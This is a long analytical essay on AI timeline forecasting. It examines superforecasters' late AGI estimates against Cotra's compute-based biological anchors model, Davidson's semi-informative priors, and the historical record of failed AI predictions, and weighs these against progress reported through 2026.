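- **Halving time of the compute requirement:** 1.3 to 2.3 years, about a third shorter than Cotra's.

Hadshar gave the superforecasters' spending forecasts almost no weight because the cost of GPT-4 had already exceeded them. Hadshar expected the superforecasters to be closer to the truth on algorithms.

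With these inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 53% chance of TAI by 2050, slightly higher than her 46%. The largest training run of 2050 would cost about $200 billion and use about 10^33 FLOP, roughly twice the computation in the worked example for Cotra. Hadshar's 2025 spending figure of $650 million was also reasonable, since it was not far above Grok 4's $490 million.

Hadshar did not adopt 53% as a personal forecast because Hadshar had formed no view on the distribution of compute requirements and was wary of a model so sensitive to its assumptions. But the estimate shows that the delay of about forty years depends on the superforecasters' figures for spending and prices. A forecaster who corrects those figures and still gives AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 has to dispute the compute requirement or doubt that an affordable training run would be enough for AGI.

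## Doubt that more compute produces general intelligence

In the rationales Hadshar quotes, eight of the nine teams raised doubts about the compute models' second premise, that a large enough training run with ordinary algorithmic progress would produce AGI. These doubts affect the expected date of AGI differently, and some have held up much better than others since 2022.

### Missing breakthroughs and hidden bottlenecks

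Several teams thought deep learning lacked something that more computation would not supply. Team 340 expected AGI to need "at least one and probably a few paradigm-shifts", and said scientific breakthroughs are extremely hard to predict. Team 337's rationale includes the view that current research is "a dead end for AGI". Team 342 cited experts who saw "fundamental limitations" in deep learning, especially in transformers, the network design behind most language models. They thought neither more computation and data nor fairly easy algorithmic improvements would remove these limitations. Some members of team 341 thought researchers would first have to understand human mental processes better.

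None of these passages identifies the limitation, but Cotra describes one candidate. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Training could get stuck at parameter values that no small change improves, even if other values would make the same network transformative. If that happened to networks of every size, no amount of compute would be enough. Cotra saw no strong reason to expect this, because simple versions of gradient descent had already produced many useful abilities, including language prediction, which seemed important for many transformative tasks.

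Team 341 also cited "many experts arguing that we will not get to AGI with current methods". Cotra replies that experts are rarely thinking about training runs as large as her upper estimates. The evolution anchor allows for a run almost twenty orders of magnitude bigger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, and she doubts that even specialists can say with confidence what such a run could not do. This is a good defence of the claim that some amount of computation would work, but it does not show that anyone will be able to afford that amount, which may be what the experts doubted.

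Team 343 objected that the biological anchors method "assumes that no major further bottlenecks are lurking". Earlier approaches to machine learning had also expanded quickly at first and then reached their limits. Growth along an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it begins to bend, so forecasters cannot tell from past data when the bend will come.

The mathematics supports team 343. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, the percentage by which growth has fallen short of a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the shortfall is only 5%, which nobody would notice in noisy data about AI. For the same reason, the data can't show that a bend is near. The argument justifies a wider range with more probability on late dates, but a forecaster also needs some evidence about where the ceiling is to move the median much.

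### Generality, the last few per cent and missing data

Team 341 expected AI to keep improving at individual tasks but thought that "generalizing may be much more difficult than expected". In its view, a model that excelled in one field and could also work in others might need more computation and data than current trends would provide. Team 343 cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that even the best systems of the time were highly specialized. The team presumed that an adversarial Turing test would expose this, since judges with two hours can keep changing the subject.

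Cotra acknowledged in 2020 that machine-learning models did not yet clearly show an important general skill, the ability to learn new skills quickly, but suggested that they might simply be too small. She estimated that the models of 2020 should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she thought their actual performance was consistent with that. Narrow systems in 2020 or 2022 were therefore weak evidence for either side, because both sides expected small models to be narrow.

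Team 343 also pointed to driverless cars, where "the first ~90% of the problem takes about 10% of the work". Team 337 saw something similar in materials science, where it judged that much of the recent progress from machine learning was easy early gains or proof of concept.

If the first 90% of a problem takes 10% of the work, each remaining percentage point takes 81 times as much work as each earlier one, but the whole job is only ten times as large as the part already done. If work means effective compute, a tenfold increase takes about a year at the growth rate Epoch measured, or about nine years on the superforecasters' path. The last 10% causes a long delay only if the kind of work it needs grows slowly, as it may when engineers have to find rare failures and fix them one by one.

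Two teams also raised doubts about data. Team 341 wrote that most problems would have no training data, since "most human behavior is not yet digitized". Team 340 thought AI had succeeded only in areas with large, reliable data sets.

Cotra's model leaves this problem mostly unanswered. Cotra estimates how much computation would be enough "given access to the requisite data and environments", and by her own numbers that data would be enormous. Her median for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and the network performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3 × 10^18 subjective seconds, or 3 billion times the 32 years of experience in her lifetime anchor. GPT-3 had learned from about 100 lifetimes of text. Nobody could collect that much human experience, so developers would have to generate nearly all of the data or find a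 method that needs far less.

Cotra sketched how developers could obtain some of the missing data. To automate customer-service calls, they would train a model on internet text and then on transcripts of recorded calls, have it answer live calls, and keep improving it with ratings from customers and supervisors. This method works when each task is short and someone can quickly judge the result, but it would be much harder to use for a job whose results take a year to appear.

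### Replies from the same teams

The main counterargument was the scaling hypothesis, which team 343 summarized as the claim that "no further theoretical breakthroughs are needed to build AGI". The team noted that the hypothesis had recently become more popular and had made early dates seem more credible. Epoch AI offered some support for it in 2022. Training computation had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while measured algorithmic efficiency had improved only 44-fold since 2012. The second figure is for image recognition, so the comparison is rough, but it suggested that researchers had achieved most of their progress by using bigger computers.

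Willison (2024) quotes a later recollection by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that shows why GPT-3 persuaded so many people. Karpathy recalled that in earlier years he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. GPT-3 showed that just training a bigger model improved it at many practical tasks, so better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity". Karpathy added that this might not last forever.

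Teams 336 and 341 both mentioned Gato as evidence against the doubt about generality. DeepMind introduced Gato in 2022 as a network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It showed that a single network can have many skills, but it was weaker evidence that a network can do well at something outside its training, which is the harder part of generality. Team 343 gave a better example, GPT-3, which could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. The team's rationale on AI risk, which Hadshar also quotes, includes the argument that further scaling should bring more such abilities, up to and including general intelligence.

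Team 344 pointed to several models that Google and DeepMind had recently announced, including PaLM, the mathematics model Minerva and the programming model AlphaCode. A member thought most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have given very low odds that any of these would exist by 2022. The member argued that after such surprises, only someone very confident in their own theory of general intelligence could say that AGI was still far away. This is a fair challenge to team 337's "dead end" claim, though it does not by itself support an early date.

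Team 343 also wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly set themselves seemingly impossible tasks and accomplished them within a decade or two. But researchers tend to choose milestones that are clearly defined and can be scored, and the team cautioned that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI".

Team 336 gave perhaps the most useful reply. It thought deep learning probably had bottlenecks that computation and data could not practically overcome, but pointed out that "not all bottlenecks need to be overcome" for AGI to arrive this century. A sceptic therefore has to show that a particular weakness would prevent the forecast outcome, which the rationales rarely try to do. The team also warned that most of its members might be drastically underestimating near-term progress.

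### Where the doubts enter a compute model

In a compute-requirement model, these doubts can raise R, the number of FLOP needed. They can also stretch the upper tail of the distribution for R, or add a probability, here called q, that no amount of computation would be enough. The formula then becomes

P(t) = (1 − q) × Pr[ R ≤ G(t) × S(t) × A(t) ]

where the second factor now assumes that some amount would work.

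| Doubt | Examples | Natural place in the model | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning needs a breakthrough | Teams 337, 340, 342 | A larger q, or a waiting time outside the model | A permanent ceiling on the probability, or a delay until the discovery |
| Unseen bottlenecks | Teams 343, 344 | A fatter upper tail for R | More probability on late dates, with little change in the median |
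| Single skills do not combine | Teams 341, 343 | A higher R, for example through a longer horizon | A delay that depends on how fast effective compute grows |
| The last few per cent are hardest | Teams 337, 343 | A higher R for AGI than for merely useful AI | A longer gap between useful AI and full substitution for labour |
| Most activity leaves no data | Teams 340, 341 | A higher R, or a separate limit on the supply of data | A delay that more computation may not shorten |

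A forecaster who doubts that more compute produces general intelligence might replace Cotra's medium-horizon network with the long-horizon one, which raises the median compute requirement about 300-fold. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, this change delays AGI by two and a half years. On the superforecasters' path, where algorithms have reached their limit, it delays AGI by about 23 years.

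A larger q lowers the probability by the same proportion in every year. In Cotra's model, q corresponds to the 10% she assigns to requirements beyond the evolution anchor. If she used the 25% she considers defensible and reduced the other anchors' weights proportionally, her probability would fall from 46% to 38% by 2050 and from 78% to 65% by 2100.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives 35% for 2070. Reducing that to their 13% for AGI would require a q of about 67%, and Cotra could not see how anyone would defend even 50%. A q of 67% is also hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' other answers, because it would limit the chance of AGI ever being developed to 33%, but they gave a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100. Unless his standard is far lower than the survey's, most of them must have thought that AGI was possible but would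 take longer.

A model in which AGI has to wait for breakthroughs fits those answers better. Suppose AGI needs three discoveries, one after another, and each takes twenty years on average, with the same chance of arriving in each year of waiting. Counting from the end of 2022, the probability of AGI is then 1% by 2030, 17% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians for Bostrom's affirmation were 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%. An expectation like team 340's, "probably a few paradigm-shifts", could therefore produce dates like theirs without any calculation about computers. The close match doesn't show that they reasoned this way, because many other assumptions would fit three numbers equally well. The same model also gives 43% by 2070, far above the survey's 13%.

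Some forecasters have accounted for general doubts like these by changing the anchor weights in Cotra's model. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn adjusted the weights to include unknown unknowns, wars and pandemics. This moved the forecast later, although 2025 to 2040 remained the most likely period for TAI. Hobbhahn warns readers to ignore the individual weights and look only at the final distribution, which is sensible because the adjusted weight on the evolution anchor no longer describes a belief about evolution.

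*Now this is forecasting* explains that the Direct Approach assumes that output indistinguishable from a person's shows human-level ability. The approach has no anchors, so a sceptic would have to doubt either this assumption or its scaling law. Someone sceptical about generality might accept that a model can write a convincing scientific paper but still doubt that it could have done the research behind it.

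### Whether algorithmic progress already includes breakthroughs

The modellers can answer the objection that AGI requires breakthroughs by pointing to the formula's term for algorithmic progress, A. Researchers measured its past growth over years in which people made important discoveries. If discoveries continue at the usual rate, the trend already includes them, and a forecaster who adds a further delay for breakthroughs counts the same difficulty twice.

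This works when a discovery saves computation, so that the old method could have reached the same result with more of it. The 44-fold gain in image recognition is a good example, because it compares how much computation AlexNet and later programs needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The ratio therefore includes the value of any new ideas in the later programs.

Telling someone who believes that deep learning will never produce AGI that it will need half as much computation every few years assumes the point in dispute. If no amount of computation would let an old method reach a result, a new method that reaches it is infinitely more efficient, and no finite trend in algorithmic efficiency (A) can represent that gain. Measurements of efficiency cannot detect such cases either, because they cover only results that the older method achieved.

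*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute, discusses an imaginary dialogue in which Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed this objection against Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky argued that if algorithms had become about fifty times more efficient since the years before deep learning, people should be able to repeat every achievement of 2021 with the old techniques and fifty times the computing power, which hardly anyone thinks they could do. The essay concludes that the model allows for normal progress in algorithms but not for paradigm shifts.

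In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra distinguishes steady, incremental progress from a breakthrough that makes an impossible training problem "broadly feasible". Her treatment of q excludes such breakthroughs by assuming that a problem beyond the evolution anchor stays unsolved until 2100. This assumption lowers the probability of TAI, so sceptics cannot object that she relied on a breakthrough, only that 10% is too small.

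A later essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives another reason to be careful with A. Three sources put the halving time for language models at 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but the essay argues that this agreement is misleading because two of the figures cover the cost of training and the other covers the cost of running a finished model. Running costs have fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate better, larger ones. Imitation makes an existing ability cheaper but does not produce a new one, so a short halving time in running costs is no evidence that the next breakthrough will come quickly.

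Doubt about deep learning need not lead to a late date. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. He and team 340 both thought AGI might need a new paradigm, but they reached opposite conclusions because he expected people working hard on the problem to find one soon, while the team thought nobody could say when it would come.

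### What data limits and reasoning models have shown

In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred. At OpenAI, models' errors in predicting unseen text fell faster in 2026 than before. They should have levelled off if a shortage of text had stopped progress in pretraining. A lack of good text may have contributed to the company's earlier trouble with pretraining, but if so, the limit was temporary. Team 340's guess that developers would find other data was more accurate than the forecast of a lasting shortage.

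Developers also found a way to improve models with less human-written text. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts many mathematics or programming tasks, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The resulting reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more computation when they run (test-time compute). A compute-requirement model like Cotra's counts only training FLOP, so it has no input for test-time compute.

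Opinions differ on whether this was the kind of breakthrough the teams expected. Astral Codex Ten describes it as one of only two kinks in the recent history of AI, but not as a paradigm shift. The kink is visible from about 2024 in the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch attributed the reduction in pretraining to better post-training, which also makes this look like ordinary algorithmic progress. But a member of team 342 could reasonably call it a new method that provided something scaling had not.

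A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* puts reinforcement learning at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than pretraining, and says its first gains looked large partly because developers had started from almost nothing. The improvement was also less general and more uneven across tasks than people had expected. The efficiency figure is a loose estimate, but unevenness is to be expected from a method that needs a program to check the answers. Reinforcement learning solved the data problem in mathematics and programming but left much of it unsolved elsewhere.

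Cotra's lowest neural network estimate, the short-horizon anchor, was too optimistic if taken literally, because AI that handles tasks of a few seconds did not transform the world. By 2026, according to an Astral Codex Ten retrospective, models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through tasks that take hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a full day. According to the same retrospective, AGI probably won't need a horizon of years either, since people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. The short-horizon anchor's error supports the teams that thought the compute requirement was higher than the optimists hoped, but effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, so the higher requirement has added little delay.

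### Proofs, and why insufficient scaling did not mean a stall

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard optimization problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, found a completely new construction in the proof. OpenAI wrote in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves from 1991, that month. Each proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

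These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that AI research in 2022 was at a dead end, since today's models developed directly from that research. They also count against the idea that such systems can only recombine what is in their data, because no one had written these proofs before. But mathematics suits these methods unusually well, because a proof checker gives a model immediate, reliable feedback and developers can produce as many practice problems as they like. Success in mathematics shows that the methods can exceed the best humans where answers can be checked, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

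The proofs also do not show that scaling alone was enough. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle this, which is to train a model with 2022 methods and 2026 compute. The smaller final training run for GPT-5 and Kaplan's emphasis on better algorithms at Anthropic are indirect evidence that new methods mattered a great deal. The teams that thought progress would need new methods as well as more compute can therefore reasonably claim to have been right.

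Their late dates also depended on the new methods being slow to arrive. Reasoning models appeared about two years after the tournament. The forecaster who expected three breakthroughs, with an average wait of twenty years for each, had a median date of about 2076. Counting reasoning models as the first breakthrough moves that median to about 2058, even if the expected wait for each of the other two stays at twenty years. Most people would also shorten that wait after seeing the first breakthrough arrive in two years. A forecaster who does not count reasoning models as a breakthrough has to explain how models proved the Unique Games Conjecture without one.

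### Epoch's test on its own work

The doubts about generality and the last few per cent have better support. *The case for AGI by 2030*, a 2025 essay, extrapolated benchmark trends to systems that would exceed humans in coding and scientific reasoning and complete projects lasting several weeks on their own. It also described a scenario where AI continued to struggle with ill-defined work. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a test of roughly this kind of work, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which six recent models attempted tasks from Epoch's own research and staff graded the results by hand.

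No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also ranked their own work above better work by people, which makes it harder to improve them by having them grade themselves.

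An average of 82% without a single pass matches the pattern team 343 predicted from driverless cars. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores also supports team 341, because skill on many separate tests did not carry over equally to a whole job. Still, the tasks came from one small organisation with a demanding standard, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The result is evidence against the claim that current models already substitute for skilled researchers, which AGI in the survey's sense would require.

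A single round of grading is much weaker evidence about the date, because it cannot measure how much work the final stretch takes, which was the subject of Team 343's argument. If models a year earlier would have scored 80% on the same tasks, the last few per cent are proving as difficult as the team feared, but if they would have scored 40%, the remaining gap could close within a year or two.

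## Base rates and the record of failed AI predictions

Some of the teams' reasons for late AGI dates required no opinion about deep learning. In rationales Hadshar quotes, several teams relied on about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI. Team 341 based its "long view" on this record.

Team 340 wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism" and that every expert forecast should be treated with some scepticism. Teams 336 and 337 cited Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist known for bold predictions. Team 341 wrote that experts tend to be optimistic about their own fields. Team 337 suspected that Metaculus had the same bias, and expected unusually fast progress in algorithms to slow towards the average.

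The rationales also contain the opposite advice. Team 341 suggested that it might be wise to defer somewhat to Cotra and Kurzweil, who had thought about the question for a long time, and to Metaculus, which had a solid record. (Kurzweil is also cited in the rationales as a warning.) Team 343 noted that progress in particular areas of AI was often ahead of expert predictions. Team 341 also observed that forecasts were moving earlier. Metaculus's date for AGI had come forward by 15 years within months, and the median wait in a survey of AI researchers had shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022. But six years had passed in between, so the researchers' date moved only from 2061 to 2059.

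A poor record of predictions is a reason to ignore predictions, but it isn't by itself a reason to think AGI is far away. A forecaster who ignores them still needs a starting point. The obvious one is a base rate, which is hard to use for AGI because AGI has never happened.

### What 66 years without AGI imply

When there have been no successes, dividing successes by attempts gives a probability of zero, which would mean that nothing new can ever happen. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assuming at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. After N failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(N + 2), as if one success and one failure had been seen before the first trial.

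Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, which gives 66 failures by the end of 2022 and a chance of 1 in 68 for 2023. The chance of failing for m more years is

67/68 × 68/69 × … × (66 + m)/(67 + m) = 67/(67 + m)

so the chance of AGI within m years is m/(67 + m). That is about 36% by 2060, 42% by 2070 and 54% by 2100, and it reaches 50% in 2089. Starting the count 75 years before the tournament instead only lowers the 2070 figure to 39%.

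The superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 is less than a third of what this rule gives. Their tournament answers, including the 2060 median for advanced AI, are more optimistic than the rule in the long run. So 66 years without AGI are not enough to justify the lowest forecasts, and someone who gives 13% needs a further reason.

One possible reason is that Laplace's rule gives probabilities that are too high. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that the Dartmouth attendees, using this rule, would have assigned a 50% probability to AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. If they had counted months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year, and a sensible prior should reflect that.

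### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson, who did this work at Open Philanthropy, keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but makes its hidden assumptions adjustable. The forecaster chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, and the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the very first trial. A fourth input, the number of virtual successes, sets how quickly failures lower that chance. Davidson mostly sets it to one. If f is the first-trial probability and n trials have failed, the chance of success within m more trials is then

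m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. When each trial is a calendar year, Davidson's central value for f is 1/300, and his preferred range is 1/1,000 to 1/100.

These values come from reference classes, groups of past events that resemble the development of AGI in some respect. The table shows the formula's result for each class, counting years from 1956 and starting from the end of 2022.

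| Basis for the first-trial probability | Value | AGI by 2060 | AGI by 2070 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 36% | 42% | 54% |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society (an upper limit) | 1/130 | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 14% | 17% | 25% |
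| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, conservative reading | 1/300 | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| Bottom of Davidson's preferred range | 1/1,000 | 3% | 4% | 7% |

The survey's 13% corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/256, close to Davidson's central value. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost, which is also close to the survey's definition. At least one team, Team 341, knew these results and quoted Karnofsky's summary of them, which gives 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Linear interpolation between the last two gives about 15% by 2070. A forecaster who relied on Davidson's prior and little else would have given the survey answer, though no rationale shows anyone deriving it this way.

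The failures change this calculation surprisingly little. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 66 failed years lower the annual chance of success from 1/300 to 1/366. If AI research had begun only at the end of 2022, the same prior would give 14% by 2070 instead of 12%. Nearly all the pessimism comes from the initial assumption that a project like AGI has a median duration of about 300 years. Davidson also concludes that a very low probability requires having expected, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Team 341's "long view" therefore rests mostly on a belief about how hard AGI is, and much less on 75 years without AGI.

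That belief is difficult to test. Davidson considers the ambitious goals of scientific fields the most relevant class and lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he adjusts downwards. The data are best for mathematical conjectures, but he finds them the least informative, since proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He describes all these arguments as fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Changing 1/300 by up to a factor of three in either direction gives a probability of AGI by 2070 between about 5% and 23%.

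A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the prior useless because it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson replies to such objections that nobody has to believe in literal trials. The formula is a way to assign probabilities to how long a hard project might take, and other formulas with similar inputs give similar results. He also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. These gave much lower probabilities of AGI in the first decades, but after about fifty years their probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

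The prior has a rigid shape that the superforecasters' tournament answers don't fit. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) reports that Davidson's combined model gives about 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. The superforecasters gave 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for Bostrom affirming by those years that AGI exists. If each calendar year from 1956 counts as a trial, the prior can't reach 50% by 2060, because even the highest possible first-trial probability gives only 37%. Forecasters who put little probability on this decade and a great deal on the second half of the century must have had some picture of AI progressing towards a goal, which a count of failed years doesn't provide.

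### Counting compute instead of years

A year in which researchers have a thousand times as much computing power should arguably count as more than one trial. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system, and separately as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have worked on AI. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with compute. His overall estimate of 8% averages the three and gives some weight to AGI being impossible.

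By Davidson's figures, the largest computation grew by almost 18 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, about 11 of them from cheaper computing and the rest from bigger budgets. He expected between 3.3 and 6.3 more by 2036, depending on whether spending on the largest run reached $100 million or $100 billion. Grok 4, trained in 2025, used 3.2 powers of ten more than GPT-3, so nearly all the growth in his lower scenario happened eleven years early. The trials represented by that growth also failed, which lowers the estimated chance of success per trial. But anyone who expects such growth to continue has to expect many more trials soon.

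With this definition, the base rate depends on the first premise of the compute models. The superforecasters' inputs imply 700-fold growth in the largest training run. Even with a very high first-trial probability, that growth gives at most about a 13% chance of AGI by 2050. A superforecaster who expected slow growth in spending and also cited the base rate may have counted the same reason twice.

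### Whether the early failures count

A compute modeller can explain the failed AI predictions of the 1960s by saying that nobody had a big enough computer. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978 and cost about $500 million. If computing became cheaper at a steady rate between 1956 and 2020, that sum would have bought about 2 × 10^18 FLOP in 1978. That is far below even Cotra's lifetime anchor, and at her estimate of the brain's speed, one brain does that much computation in half an hour.

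Davidson allows for this by moving the start of the count to about 2000, when computing power comparable with a brain's first became affordable. Under Laplace's rule, this raises the chance of AGI by 2070 from 42% to 68% and moves the median from 2089 to 2045. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance rises only from 12% to 13%, because the early failures had little effect on the estimate. The argument that early computers were too weak is therefore a good answer to someone who says that AI has always failed, but it barely changes the forecast of someone who expected AGI to take centuries.

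Starting the count in 2000 also assumes part of what it is meant to support. It makes sense if computing power was the main obstacle, but a forecaster who thinks the field lacked ideas has no reason to exclude the earlier failures. A much earlier start changes the estimate less than one might expect. The count could begin in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate work since then. Davidson weights each year by population or by economic or technological growth, so all the years before 1956 amount to only a few hundred trials. Starting that early lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to between 1% and 7%.

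A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* proposed adjusting the dates earlier. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling, so a typical person in that group should expect AGI soon. But people could have made the same argument during every earlier period of growth, and they would have been wrong each time.

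### How bad the predictions were

Early AI researchers were too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their original sources, places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, thought the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. I. J. Good had predicted a date of 1978, but by 1970 he had changed it to "c. 1994 ± 10".

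Some of the most famous examples of failed AI predictions are unreliable. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, other researchers complained of invented quotations, and the article misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services.

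A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a more representative picture. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. When the XPT took place 50 years later, only the third group had not been proved wrong. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that the survey's respondents were not substantially more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. Either side could cite this finding, since modern researchers may be making the same mistake.

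Muehlhauser finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and that the next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The phrase "seventy-five years of optimistic predictions" therefore mostly describes the first two decades. About 70% of the collected forecasts come from the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, and one set of interviews from 2011 and 2012, so the forecasts are also less independent than they look.

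In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that experts contradicted one another, and that expert predictions resembled both non-expert predictions and predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. These findings are good evidence against deferring to experts, as team 341 suggested, but much weaker evidence for a late date, because an uninformative prediction should not change a forecaster's estimate.

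Kurzweil's record is poor where people have checked it. Volunteers scored 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019 and judged more than half wrong. His predictions for 2009 had done better, with about as many right as wrong. The five 2019 predictions that every assessor marked false all concerned virtual reality or remote physical presence, so they are better evidence that he was too early about gadgets than that he misjudged AI. His best-known date for human-level AI, 2029, was still in the future when the teams cited him.

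### Metaculus and the errors since 2016

Team 337 cited *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) as evidence of Metaculus's optimism. Dillon looked at 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The site's users expected about 17 of the developments to happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a count that low would have a probability of about 2.5%. But progress in AI affects many questions at once, so Dillon called the evidence weak. The questions also had a median length of 77 days, which makes them a doubtful guide to forecasts for 2060. On 16 other questions that asked for a number, half of the results showed faster or riskier progress than expected and half showed the reverse.

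*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) later analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament with prize money and found no overall bias. Metaculus forecasts were too low for AI performance on benchmarks and too high for the growth of computing power and the number of papers. The benchmark result is more relevant, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that have little to do with AI. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, the site's own review of 152 questions, found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Team 337's suspicion was fair, but the evidence never justified adding decades to a forecast.

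Shortly before the XPT, superforecasters had made the opposite error and underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the forecasting company Hypermind asked some of them to predict AI scores for June 2022. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, reports that they expected 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many professional subjects, they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had expected even slower progress on MATH. Cotra is a party to this dispute, but the scores are public, and they support team 343's remark about progress exceeding expert predictions.

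Surveyed researchers predicted some AI milestones too early and others too late, depending on the subject. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their forecasts with what happened. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs by 2026, but it could by 2021. They also expected it to beat the best human players at Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but it had done neither when the table was published. Moving every date later to correct for optimism would have improved the robotics forecasts but made the language forecasts worse.

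Deference also has a selection problem, because people who bet confidently on AI attract more essays than people who bet just as confidently on technologies that failed. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, admits to having thought that people who staked their careers on AI early were making a bad bet, which then succeeded enormously. Those people were right that AI would be very important, but this does not show that any of them could predict the year AGI would arrive. On the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky reports searching widely for systematic evidence about futurists and finding mainly that their record is hard to judge.

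### When a trend should replace the base rate

Davidson built his prior for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. The prior deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. He says the method becomes less useful when people can measure how far they have come toward a goal and how fast they are progressing. For example, Laplace's rule is a poor way to predict when a chip will have a certain number of transistors, because decades of data on transistor counts give a better answer.

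Compute models are meant to provide such a measurement. In 2022, forecasters could estimate the growth of effective compute, but they had only a very wide range for how much AGI would need. A forecaster should therefore start from the base rate and adjust it for the compute evidence. Raising Davidson's 12% probability of AGI by 2070 to 50% takes evidence about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. Starting from the 42% given by Laplace's rule, the evidence need only be 1.4 times as likely. Much of the disagreement about how seriously to take compute models could therefore come from different priors, even among people who interpret the evidence in the same way.

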